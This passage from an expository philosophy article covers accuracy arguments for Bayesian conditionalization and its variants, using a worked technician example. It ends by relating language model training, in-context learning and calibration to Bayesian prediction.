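| Light off | 0.520 | 0.516 |

The alternative, which has a different prior as well as a different plan, is more accurate in all three cases. Keeping the original prior and only lowering the planned credence to 2/3 would not dominate the technician's combination, because a credence of 0.9 is more accurate than 2/3 if the light is on and the machine is faulty.

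The general proof extends the geometry behind the dominance argument for probabilism. The three numbers form a point (0.6, 0.4, x), where x is the planned credence. Each state has an ideal point, which replaces every number that counts in that state with the truth value and keeps the others unchanged. The ideal points are (1, 1, 1) if the light is on and the machine is faulty, (1, 0, 0) if the light is on and the machine is sound, and (0, 0, x) if the light is off. For (0.6, 0.4, x) to be a weighted average of these, the weights must be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The last coordinate then gives x = 0.4 + 0.4x, so x = 2/3. Any other plan puts the point outside the set of weighted averages, and moving it to the nearest point of that set lowers the penalty in every state. Pettigrew and Briggs show that some combination of coherent credences and a conditionalizing plan also lowers the penalty in every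 state.

Their theorem covers scores that are additive, continuous and strictly proper, and that treat propositions alike if they have the same credence and truth value. It makes three claims:

- Any combination that contains incoherent credences is at least weakly dominated by a coherent and conditionalizing one.
- Any combination in which the plan does not conditionalize on the prior is strongly dominated by a coherent and conditionalizing one.
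- Nothing even weakly dominates a coherent and conditionalizing combination.

*Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* (Nielsen 2021) gives a counterexample to the last claim. There are three possible states, and the evidence will reveal whether the first is actual. A person has credence 0 in the first state and 1/2 in each of the others. If the evidence shows that the first state is actual, they plan to become certain of the second. This is absurd, but it counts as conditionalizing because the definition doesn't constrain responses to evidence that had zero credence. If they planned to become certain of the first state instead, and kept everything else the same, their Brier penalty would be lower by 4 in the first state and equal in the other two. The new combination of credences and plan therefore weakly dominates the original.

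The error matters because the argument relies on Undominated Dominance, which requires that nothing even weakly dominates the conditionalizing combination that beats a faulty one. The counterexample shows that something might. Nielsen repaired the argument by adding a condition, named after the statistician David Blackwell, that a plan should give credence 1 to whatever evidence the person learns. Nothing even weakly dominates a coherent, conditionalizing combination that meets this condition, and every combination that fails to conditionalize is strongly dominated by one that does meet it, so the original conclusion stands. Nielsen also showed that an incoherent prior is strongly dominated, which strengthens the first claim.

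The two accuracy arguments support norms with different scopes. Greaves and Wallace's argument takes the prior as given, so it implies that the technician, with these credences, should plan 2/3 rather than 0.9. The dominance argument rules out only the combination of these credences with a plan of 0.9. The technician could avoid dominance by planning 2/3, or by keeping the 0.9 plan and having prior credences of 0.54 and 0.06 in the two states where the light is on, since 0.54/0.6 is 0.9. Pettigrew and Briggs see the dominance norm as a requirement of consistency, which need not always be decisive. If a person cannot give up an unreasonable prior, a sensible plan that is inconsistent with it may be better than a plan that fits it.

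David Lewis's Dutch book argument is a practical counterpart to dominance. Suppose the over-updating technician sells a bookmaker a ticket for $66.67 that pays $100 if the machine is faulty, and agrees to refund the price if the light is off. The technician also buys a ticket from the bookmaker for $6 that pays $10 if the light is on. Both prices are fair by the technician's prior. If the light comes on, the technician's credence that the machine is faulty rises to 0.9, so the technician considers $90 a fair price for the first ticket and buys it back. The technician loses $19.33 if the light is on and $6 if it is off.

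### From making the plan to following it

When the light comes on, the technician has to adopt new credences, and the theorem about plans does not directly apply to that choice. If the technician still uses the prior to compare credences by expected accuracy, the squared penalty averaged over all four states is 0.278 for moving to 2/3 and 0.250 for staying at 0.5. Strict propriety guarantees that the prior credence has the lowest expected penalty when the prior is used to calculate it. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, points out that someone who reasoned this way would never learn anything.

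The plan looked better beforehand because it set different credences for different evidence. After the light comes on, the prior still assigns credence 0.4 to the light being off, in which case moving to 2/3 would be a mistake. The prior is out of date, so it is not obvious why the technician should consult it.

One proposal is that it is irrational to abandon a plan if nothing unforeseen has happened, a principle Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence. Together with Greaves and Wallace's result, it implies that people should actually conditionalize. Gallow doubts the principle. In a puzzle due to Gregory Kavka, it may be rational before midnight to plan to drink a toxin the next day, but not rational to drink it when the time comes. Even if people should generally keep to their plans, a person who cares only about accuracy has no obvious reason to keep to a plan that no longer maximizes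 expected accuracy.

Another proposal treats a plan as a disposition, so that a person who fails to conditionalize never had a conditionalizing plan. In *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, Rooyakkers (2024) objects that this works only for someone whose response to each piece of evidence is fixed in advance. Such an agent is closer to a trained predictor than to a person, because people often intend one thing and do another. Schultheis similarly distinguishes adopting a rule, which means intending to follow it, from following it successfully.

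#### Leaving out the states that the evidence excludes

Leitgeb and Pettigrew give an argument that does not mention plans. After learning E, a person should choose the credences with the lowest expected penalty by the old credences, counting only the states in which E is true. For the technician's credence x in a fault, the quantity to minimize is

0.4(1 − x)² + 0.2x² = 0.6(x − 2/3)² + 0.133

which is lowest at 2/3. Leitgeb and Pettigrew proved the result for squared penalties, and it holds for any strictly proper score.

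Gallow makes two objections. First, the weights in this sum, 0.4 and 0.2, do not add up to 1, so the sum is not an expected value and the usual reasons for maximizing expected value do not support maximizing it. Second, Gallow asks why a person should ignore the states where the light is off. The natural answer, that the evidence rules them out, relies on a rule about respecting evidence, when the aim was to derive such rules from the pursuit of accuracy alone.

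The result also depends on how the evidence enters the calculation. Leitgeb and Pettigrew considered a different procedure for cases in which experience fixes a person's new credences in certain propositions. The person keeps all the states in the sum but chooses only among credences that meet the constraint. Suppose the technician must become certain that the light is on, and the score is the squared error summed over the four states. The best choice is then to divide the 0.4 credence previously given to the light being off equally between the two remaining states, so the technician's credence in a fault becomes 0.6 instead of 2/3. Gallow uses an example from Benjamin Levinstein to show how badly this procedure can go wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in ghosts learns which of two doors hides a prize. Their credence in ghosts rises to 0.32, even though they regard the prize's location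 as irrelevant to whether ghosts exist.

#### Changing what counts as accurate

Gallow's own proposal keeps the prior and the full expected value but changes the measure of epistemic value. After a person learns E, every set of credences gets the same fixed value in any state where E is false. The technician then minimizes

0.4(1 − x)² + 0.2x² + 0.4k

where k is the fixed penalty in states where the light is off. Since k does not depend on x, the minimum is again at 2/3. The weights now add up to 1, so this is a genuine expected value. The new measure is no longer strictly proper for someone who still has doubts about E, and so the prior no longer favors itself.

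This account assumes that learning something gives a person a reason to stop caring about accuracy in the states it rules out. The reason is still evidential, but it applies to what the person values, not directly to their credences. Park's *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes* (2025) extends the approach to experiences that leave a person uncertain of what they have learned.

#### Pettigrew's return to the earlier argument

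Pettigrew accepted Gallow's objections and adopted the changed measure in a book, but later defended the original argument in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The new defense adapts work by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran, who start with a person's credences and values and put conditions on how the person combines them into preferences. The person should prefer an option that is better in every state compatible with the evidence. If two options differ only in two equally probable states, both compatible with the evidence, and one option's advantage in the first state equals its disadvantage in the second, the person should be indifferent between them. Preferences should also stay the same when someone describes the states in finer detail.

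With a few standard assumptions, these conditions imply that people should rank options by the sum that Leitgeb and Pettigrew used. The technician's case shows roughly why. The technician has a credence of 0.4 that the light is on and the machine is faulty, and 0.2 that the light is on and the machine is sound. Splitting the first state into two states of 0.2 each gives three equally probable states, and the technician should give equal weight to gains and losses in each.

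Pettigrew answers the charge of smuggling in an evidential rule by saying that people who value accuracy care about how accurate they actually are. Their evidence rules out some states, so better accuracy in those states does not make up for worse accuracy in others. This seems a good answer, but it requires evidence to guide choice before the person has updated on it. In a comment on the post, Gallow gives the example of someone whose evidence implies that trapped miners are in shaft A, but who has not taken it in and still thinks shaft B equally likely. Pettigrew's conditions favor protecting shaft A, even if protecting neither shaft has the highest expected value by the person's actual credences. Pettigrew accepts this result because he thinks it can be irrational to act on credences that were formed irrationally.

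All three calculations still use the prior to compare the states that remain. They give 2/3 because the technician used to think a fault twice as likely as no fault if the light was on. Pettigrew argued in a 2016 book that no epistemic reason compels a person to keep trusting earlier judgments once new evidence has shown the old credences to be deficient. Rooyakkers tries to avoid relying on the prior by using dominance. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the earlier and later credences, with Gallow's fixed value for the later ones in states that the evidence rules out. If a pair of earlier and later credences violates conditionalization, another pair dominates it. The figures in the table above also illustrate this result, if 0.9 is the credence that the technician actually adopts when the light comes on.

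This argument also relies on Gallow's assumption about value, and it counts against only the pair, not either member alone. Pettigrew and Briggs give the example of a person who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind in the afternoon and sells the tickets to a friend at a small loss. The person would have been better off never buying them, whatever happened, yet each decision may have been reasonable at the time. Similarly, a technician who moves to 0.9 might have come to think that the earlier credences were wrong.

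## Where the arguments for conditionalization stop applying

The arguments so far assume that the technician becomes certain of a proposition about the warning light, that the proposition is true, and that it comes from a list of mutually exclusive alternatives known in advance. Each of these assumptions can fail, and the failures affect which response to the evidence is best for accuracy.

### Evidence that leaves some doubt

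Suppose the technician glimpses the light through a dirty window. It looks lit, and the technician's credence that it is on rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing about the light has become certain, so there is no proposition about it to conditionalize on. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. If experience fixes new credences q₁, …, qₘ in the cells E₁, …, Eₘ of a partition, the new credence in any proposition X should be

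q₁ × c(X given E₁) + … + qₘ × c(X given Eₘ)

where c is the prior. The technician's credence in a fault becomes 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58. If the light were certain to be on, the rule would give 2/3, so it includes conditionalization as a special case. It leaves the credences conditional on each cell unchanged, which seems right if the glimpse is evidence about the machine only because it is evidence about the light.

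Leitgeb and Pettigrew's procedure from the previous section is to choose the permitted credences with the lowest expected penalty, calculated using the prior. Under squared error, this means adding the same amount to the credence in each state in a cell, provided no credence falls below zero. Jeffrey's rule instead multiplies the credences in a cell by the same factor.

| State | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
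|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, machine faulty | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Light on, machine sound | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Light off, machine faulty | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Light off, machine sound | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The expected penalty is 0.740 for their rule and 0.747 for Jeffrey's, but their rule has odd results here. It leaves the credence in a fault at 0.5, even though a lit light is evidence of a fault. It also makes the technician rule out the possibility that the machine is faulty and its light is off, which the glimpse gave no reason to do.

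Levinstein took the conflict with Jeffrey's rule as a reason to reject the Brier score. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew later proved that no additive strictly proper score yields Jeffrey's rule by this route. Such a score counts the credence in every proposition, including those that cut across the cells, such as "faulty". Moving credence from "on and faulty" to "on and sound" lowers the credence in "faulty", and the effect on the expected penalty depends partly on the credence in "off and faulty". Jeffrey's rule divides up the 0.8 without using that credence.

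Log loss does yield Jeffrey's rule if it counts only the credence in the actual state. The expected loss is the sum of −c(s) ln x(s) over the states s, where c(s) is the old credence and x(s) is the new one. If the total new credence in a cell is fixed, this sum is lowest when the new credences in that cell are proportional to the old ones. But as noted earlier, this form of log loss cannot support the argument for probabilism.

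Leitgeb and Pettigrew think both rules can be correct, for different constraints. If experience also requires the credences conditional on each cell to stay fixed, only Jeffrey's rule satisfies the constraints, so accuracy plays no part in the choice. The case for Jeffrey's rule then depends on a judgment about what the experience showed. Jason Konek suggests instead that the technician add a new proposition, "I had that experience", work out how probable the experience was in each state, and then conditionalize on the new proposition.

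### Evidence that may be false

Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments for conditionalization, both practical and epistemic, assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. But sunlight on the glass might make the technician certain that the light is on when it is off. The technician would then adopt the credences planned for a lit light, while Greaves and Wallace's calculation would score the credences planned for an unlit one. Rescorla gave a new Dutch book argument that avoids the assumption.

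Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, gives a corresponding accuracy argument. It starts from a principle, adapted from Bas van Fraassen, that a person's prior should be a mixture of the posteriors they might end up with, meaning a weighted average that uses the same weights for every proposition. Pettigrew proves that if the prior is not such a mixture, there is another prior and a replacement for each posterior that together have a lower total penalty, whatever the state of the world and whichever posterior the person ends up with. If the prior is a mixture, no such replacements exist.

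Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 in X and is sure to have a credence of 1/2 later. Their current credence is not a weighted average of their possible later credences, because the only possible one is 1/2. The squared penalties for the two credences add up to 0.694 if X is true and 0.361 if it is false. Holding a credence of 5/12 at both times would lower these totals to 0.681 and 0.347.

Conditionalization follows from the principle if each possible posterior assigns credence 1 to a different cell. Suppose the technician will become certain either that the light is on or that it is off. Only the first posterior gives any credence to the light being on, so its weight must be 0.6, the prior credence that the light is on. The prior credence of 0.4 in "on and faulty" must then equal 0.6 times the first posterior's credence in a fault, so the posterior credence in a fault is 2/3. The derivation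 does not require the light to be on when the technician becomes certain that it is.

The derivation takes the technician's certainty as given, but someone who knows about the sunlight might plan to be less certain. Suppose the technician always has the impression that the light is on when it is on, and has the same impression a tenth of the time when the light is off, whether or not the machine is faulty. The impression has a probability of 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. Given the impression, the light is on with probability 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, and the machine is faulty with probability 0.41/0.64, or about 0.64. A plan to adopt these credences has better expected accuracy than a plan to become certain that the light is on and adopt a credence of 2/3 that the machine is faulty.

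### Conditionalizing on having learned something

The sunlight case illustrates a general result. Greaves and Wallace's proof groups states by which proposition is true, but a plan assigns credences according to which proposition the person learns. These groupings match only if the person is sure to learn each proposition exactly when it is true. Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017) gives the example of someone about to turn on a radio, who might learn that it is raining in Singapore, though it could be raining there even if the radio produces only static.

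Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing the person learns from the experience. If learning nothing counts as a possibility, exactly one such proposition is true, so these propositions form a partition even if the things the person might learn overlap or are false. The four steps of the earlier proof still work with L(E) in place of E. Schoenfield concludes that the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on L(E) when one learns E.

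#### A Monty Hall case

The Monty Hall problem shows how far apart the two rules can be. A prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and a contestant picks door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty. If both are empty, the host tosses a coin to choose between them. The contestant's prior credences are:

| Prize | Host opens door 1 | Host opens door 3 |
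|---|---|---|
| Behind door 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Behind door 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Behind door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose the host opens door 1, and the strongest thing the contestant learns is that the prize is not behind it. Conditionalizing on this content removes the first row and leaves doors 2 and 3 with 1/2 each. Conditionalizing on having learned it also removes the right-hand column, because the contestant would have learned something else if the host had opened door 3. Door 2 then gets (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 and door 3 gets 2/3.

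The expected Brier score across the three doors is 0.50 for the first plan and 0.44 for the second. The original proof doesn't apply because "not behind door 1" and "not behind door 3" are both true when the prize is behind door 2. If Greaves and Wallace's formula summed over these two propositions, it would count that state twice.

The first plan also violates the mixture principle, since the credence in door 2 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) uses an example from Bernhard Salow to show how someone could exploit this. A person who wants to believe that they are popular asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if they are, and otherwise under cup 1 or cup 3 at random. The friend then reveals an empty cup, but never cup 2. If the person conditionalizes on the content of what they learn, their credence that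 they are popular rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. They know in advance that this will happen whether they are popular or not. If they instead conditionalize on having learned that content, their credence stays at 1/3. Gallow's version of the reflection principle rules out such schemes by requiring a present credence to equal the expected future one. Researchers also use this requirement, called the martingale property, to test language models.

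A natural reply is that the contestant learns more than the location of an empty door, since they also see the host open door 1 and notice their own credences change. Once the evidence includes these facts, the possibilities form a partition and the two rules agree. This is a good reply for Monty Hall, where the error comes from leaving out part of the evidence, but Schoenfield doubts that it works in general. A reporter might announce the rain in a British accent, with a slight emphasis on one word. Someone who hears the announcement could learn that it had these features, but could also fail to notice them. To guarantee a partition, people would have to be certain beforehand that they would notice everything they could learn about their experience.

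#### Which plans are available

Conditionalizing on L(E) makes a person certain that they have learned E whenever they have. This will seem too demanding to the many philosophers who think people can have evidence without being in a position to know that they have it. Schoenfield claims only that anyone who thinks rational updating maximizes expected accuracy is committed to the rule, and doesn't insist that the rule is rational.

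Aaron Bronfman considered avoiding the commitment by comparing only plans that a person can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that people can be reasonably mistaken about their abilities. A parent might be convinced that, whatever the evidence, they will be certain their child is the best player on the team. If only plans the parent believes possible count, the parent would have to be certain that the child is the best even after seeing that the child is mediocre, and even if the parent can in fact judge fairly. Schoenfield also thinks Greaves and Wallace were asking how an ideal reasoner should process information. Such a reasoner can work out L(E) from E as easily as it can work out E's logical consequences.

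Gallow objects that planning to respond to each experience with particular credences assumes that people control which credences they end up with. In Gallow's analogy, a screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and a person tries to press the matching button. Each button gives the person different credences. The person's hands shake, so they sometimes press a neighboring button without realizing it. They can choose which credences each button gives them, but they can't ensure that they always press the right one.

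Suppose that the four numbers are equally likely, and that the person presses the right button 80% of the time and each of its two neighbors 10% of the time. Under Schoenfield's rule, button 2 would make the person certain that the screen showed 2. This would be wrong one time in five, for an expected Brier score of 0.40. If the button instead set credences of 0.8 in 2 and 0.1 in each of 1 and 3, the expected score would be 0.34. The general formula that Gallow derives has the same form as Jeffrey's rule:

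new credence in X = the sum, over each possible experience f, of c(X given f) × c(f given the response that occurred)

Here "f" means that f was the experience, and "response" means the person's resulting credences. For someone who never makes mistakes, the second factor is 1 for the right experience and 0 for the others, and the formula reduces to Schoenfield's rule. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) also discusses unreliable planners. For example, someone who plans to be fully confident in every truth will probably become fully confident in some falsehoods by mistake.

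Gallow's objection seems right about fallible reasoners, but it addresses a different question. Schoenfield's rule describes the best response for someone who will respond as planned, while Gallow's describes how to allow for one's own errors. Horowitz (2025) separates these issues differently in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, arguing that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. Some people deny that we always know what our evidence is. Schultheis thinks the usual argument against them relies on assumptions they reject, but still concludes that they must give up either conditionalization or the idea that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy.

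### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Under Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a person values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25, not $50. Campbell-Moore and Salow found that, for someone who values options this way, Greaves and Wallace's argument supports a plan other than conditionalizing.

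The proof fails at its last step, which treats each cell separately. In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the others, so the best response to a lit light can depend on how accurate the technician will be if the light is off. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument for conditionalization considers only states in which the evidence is true, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it still works for risk-weighted choice. A cautious person could therefore prefer one response when planning and another after getting the evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow also showed that accuracy can sometimes require such a person to turn down free evidence, which someone who maximizes expected accuracy never has to do.

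### Reasoners with limited computation or memory

Thirty logically independent propositions allow 2³⁰ combinations of truth values, more than a billion. Keeping credences coherent across all of them is beyond most reasoners. The dominance theorem only guarantees that a fully coherent alternative would be better, so it doesn't show that getting closer to coherence is an improvement.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel treat incoherence as a matter of degree. One of their measures is the distance from a person's credences to the nearest coherent ones, with distance defined to match the chosen measure of inaccuracy. For the Brier score this is squared distance, so credences of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X have an incoherence of 0.02, while credences of 0.75 and 0.30 have an incoherence of only 0.00125.

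De Bona and Staffel show that moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy in every state, even if the person stops partway. The Brier score is convex, so the penalty at a point between two others is at most the weighted average of their penalties. The coherent endpoint has a lower penalty than the starting point in every state, so every point in between does too. For example, moving from credences of 0.6 in both X and not-X to 0.55 in both lowers the penalty from 0.52 to 0.505, whether X is true or false.

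The direction of the change matters as much as the reduction in incoherence. Joyce's example of someone with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X illustrates this:

| Credences in X and not-X | Incoherence | Penalty if X is true | Penalty if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (original) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 and 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 and 0.35 | 0.00125 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
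| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The changes in the second and third rows move the credences toward the nearest coherent point and improve accuracy in both states. The changes in the last two rows raise only the credence in not-X. They remove most or all of the incoherence, but they make the person less accurate if X is true. As with the trick coin earlier, changing only one of the two credences improves accuracy in one state and reduces it in the other. Fine-tuning a language model so that its credences in X and not-X sum to 1 therefore need not make it more accurate.

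Betting gives a different measure of incoherence, the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. If a ticket pays $1 when its proposition is true, someone with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X will sell a ticket on each for a total of $0.80, then pay out $1 and lose $0.20. Moving the credences to 0.6 and 0.35 cuts the loss to $0.05. A repair can therefore reduce a person's exposure to a Dutch book without guaranteeing that their credences get closer to the truth.

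Accuracy arguments also apply to a reasoner with too little memory to store all its evidence. Schoenfield's theorem covers any partition of the possible states, including a partition by what the reasoner will remember, so the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having that memory. Suppose the technician tests the machine twice, and each time the light has a probability of 0.8 of coming on if the machine is faulty and 0.4 if it is sound, independently of the other test. With full memory, the technician's credence in a fault should be 0.8 after two lit lights, 0.4 after one and 0.1 after none. A technician who will remember only whether both lights came on should plan to have a credence of 0.8 if they did and 0.3 if they didn't. The limited memory raises the expected squared penalty from 0.178 to 0.190. Like the original theorem, this result doesn't account for the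 computation needed to work out the answer.

A reasoner that departs from the ideal in one respect can make a mistake by following it in another. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups of people who tossed coins of unknown bias and regularly averaged their credences with those of others. The groups were more accurate on average when people updated on their own tosses with a rival rule than when they conditionalized. According to Pettigrew, the rival rule compensated for the averaging, which was a poor way to respond to other people's evidence. Conditionalizing on all of one's evidence is still the ideal, but someone who cannot stop averaging has no guarantee that conditionalizing on the rest of their evidence will make them more accurate.

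### An earlier case against conditionalization

In *Against conditionalization* (1990), which predates Greaves and Wallace's argument, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos criticized the Dutch book arguments, among other targets. They objected that a person who sees that a combination of bets guarantees a loss can refuse it by deductive logic alone, whatever their credences. The over-updating technician could turn down the bookmaker's tickets and still plan to move to 0.9 when the light comes on.

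The plan to move to 0.9 has a worse expected penalty even if nobody offers a bet, so refusing to bet does not answer the accuracy arguments. But these arguments cover only the evidence the technician planned for. If the machine starts making a noise the technician had never considered, the prior contains no credence conditional on that noise. The technician then has to judge how likely the noise would be with and without a fault, and neither the expected-accuracy theorem nor the dominance theorem favors one judgment over another.

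## What training rewards in a language model's predictions

A trained language model has something like an updating plan, because its weights determine a prediction for every possible prompt. Greaves and Wallace judged plans by the planner's own prior, but developers select a model's plan by scoring its predictions against existing text. The selected plan therefore depends on that text and on the scoring rule.

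### Log loss and the frequencies in text

Suppose the word "rain" follows a certain passage 70% of the time and "sun" follows it the other 30%. A model's average log loss after this passage is lowest if it gives "rain" a probability of 0.7. The calculation is the same as for the person with a credence of 0.7 in rain, except that 0.7 is now a frequency in text.

For a full vocabulary, let p(t) be the true probability that token t comes next in a given context, and let q(t) be the model's probability. The average log loss is

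−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) + Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. An ideal predictor, with the lowest possible average loss in every context, therefore gives each token its true probability. A real corpus contains most long passages only once, so a real model has to generalize from similar passages. This argument doesn't guarantee that it will generalize well.

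Suppose each training document records the tosses of one coin. Half the documents come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but the documents aren't labeled by coin. Out of 1,000 documents, about 530 will begin with two heads, 125 from the fair coin and 405 from the biased one. About 427 of those 530 will continue with a third head, so after two heads the ideal predictor gives a third head a probability of 427/530, or about 0.81.

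A conditionalizer who knew about the two coins would get the same number. After two heads, the posterior for the biased coin is 405/530, or about 0.764, and the probability of another head is 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5, or about 0.81. The ideal predictor behaves as if it held this posterior, although a table of frequencies would produce the same predictions. Ignoring the two heads and predicting the overall frequency of 0.7 would add 0.029 to the average loss on the third toss. Predicting 0.9, as if the coin were certain to be the biased one, would add 0.040.

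Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state a general result for cases where a hidden variable determines how each context continues. The predictor with the lowest average log loss averages the predictions for each value of that variable, weighting each prediction by the value's posterior probability.

The proof works like Greaves and Wallace's. Both proofs group the cases by evidence and use a strictly proper score to show that the conditional probabilities are best for each group. But Greaves and Wallace weight the cases by the planner's prior, while training weights them by their frequency in the data. The ideal predictor's "prior" of 0.5 for each coin is the share of documents that came from that coin. If only a tenth of the documents came from the biased coin, the ideal predictor would assign probability 0.26 to that coin after two heads,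 and 0.61 to a third head. A predictor trained on the even mix would assign 0.81 to a third head even where biased coins were rare.

Some of the difficulties in applying the theorem to people don't arise for language models. Exactly one text precedes each token, so the possible contexts form a partition. The predictor conditions on the text having appeared, as in Schoenfield's rule, and not on the text being true. Because the weights fix the response to every prompt, adopting the plan guarantees following it.

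### Two accounts from 2021

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. In their theory each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt with the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" is evidence for that concept, and so for completing "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Their proof has several conditions:

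- Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and produces a token from each. The document's concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
- The language model fits the distribution of training documents exactly.
- The examples in the prompt are independent and share one concept, which belongs to the family of concepts behind the training documents.
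- The separators between examples, such as line breaks, are not much more likely under one concept than another, and each example starts roughly as text after a separator would.
- Under the prompt's concept, every move between hidden states has some minimum probability, so the prompt is never impossible.
- Each example favors the right concept over every rival by enough to outweigh the misleading effect of unnatural jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

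Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the right concept as the number of examples grows, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. The theorem does not establish that the model gives this answer the right probability, and it does not explain all of the paper's experimental results. On a small artificial dataset, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller models with the same training loss. A theory based only on the distribution of the training data does not account for this difference.

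In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues chose a prior and repeatedly drew artificial datasets from it. They hid one label in each dataset and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict it from the rest of the data. They called networks trained this way prior-data fitted networks. They proved that the average log loss equals the expected KL divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's prediction, plus a constant. So if some setting of the weights gives the exact Bayesian prediction, training that reaches the lowest possible loss will produce that prediction. In a language model, nobody chooses the prior or can write it down, because it depends on the mix of sources in the training text.

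Later theory needs fewer assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an analysis that limits one part of the error to log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ. The coin example shows where such a limit comes from. The ideal predictor gives any sequence at least half the probability that the correct coin gives it, so not knowing the coin adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the total log loss. Over τ tosses, this averages at most 0.69/τ per toss.

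*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how a network could do the calculation by constructing a transformer for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method of fitting curves to noisy data. Each layer does one step of an iterative calculation of the prediction's mean and variance, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Predictions for datasets larger than those in training are reliable only if the network normalizes its attention scores, which set how much each part of the input counts, and prediction gets harder as the datasets grow. The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but only experiments can show whether training finds them.

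### What Bayesian predictions do not imply

The claim that a model's predictions from a prompt are Bayesian is different from the claim that training is itself a kind of conditionalization, with a posterior over possible weights, though people often confuse the two. The log-loss argument describes the predictor with the lowest loss, not how training reaches it. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim a posterior over weights.

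Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, can give very different results from conditionalization. Suppose a model has a single weight x, its probability of heads, and each training step moves x by 0.1 times the slope of the log loss, in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting at 0.5, the model moves to 0.70 after one head. Training on the same toss again moves it to 0.84, whereas a conditionalizer learns nothing from reading the same record a second time. The order of the data matters too. If x starts again at 0.5, a head followed by a tail takes it to 0.37, but a tail followed by a head takes it to 0.63. A conditionalizer who learns these two facts ends with the same credences in either order.

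A model that makes Bayesian predictions from a prompt may still have inaccurate credences about the world. Suppose that 30% of the texts containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". With no other context, the ideal predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even if other passages in the corpus make clear that the capital is Canberra. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in GPT-4 (2023). When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text.

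Even error-free training text leads to false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, because the share of facts seen once estimates how many never appeared. For a missing birthday, the best prediction spreads probability over the whole year, which is a reasonable credence for someone who doesn't know the date. A false statement doesn't prove that the model's credence was inaccurate, because a model that picks an answer from that distribution will state a specific date, which will almost certainly be wrong.

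*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) adds that correct posterior predictions don't establish that a system believes anything. A person can work out what follows from a supposition without accepting it.

### Calibration after pretraining

Log loss somewhat encourages accurate credences where most of the relevant text is true. One sign of this is calibration. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other confidence levels.

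In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its log loss. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer. They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with about 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were almost all well calibrated, including the small ones. Calibration was poor when models reasoned step by step about math problems, where a model usually can't predict its final answer at the start.

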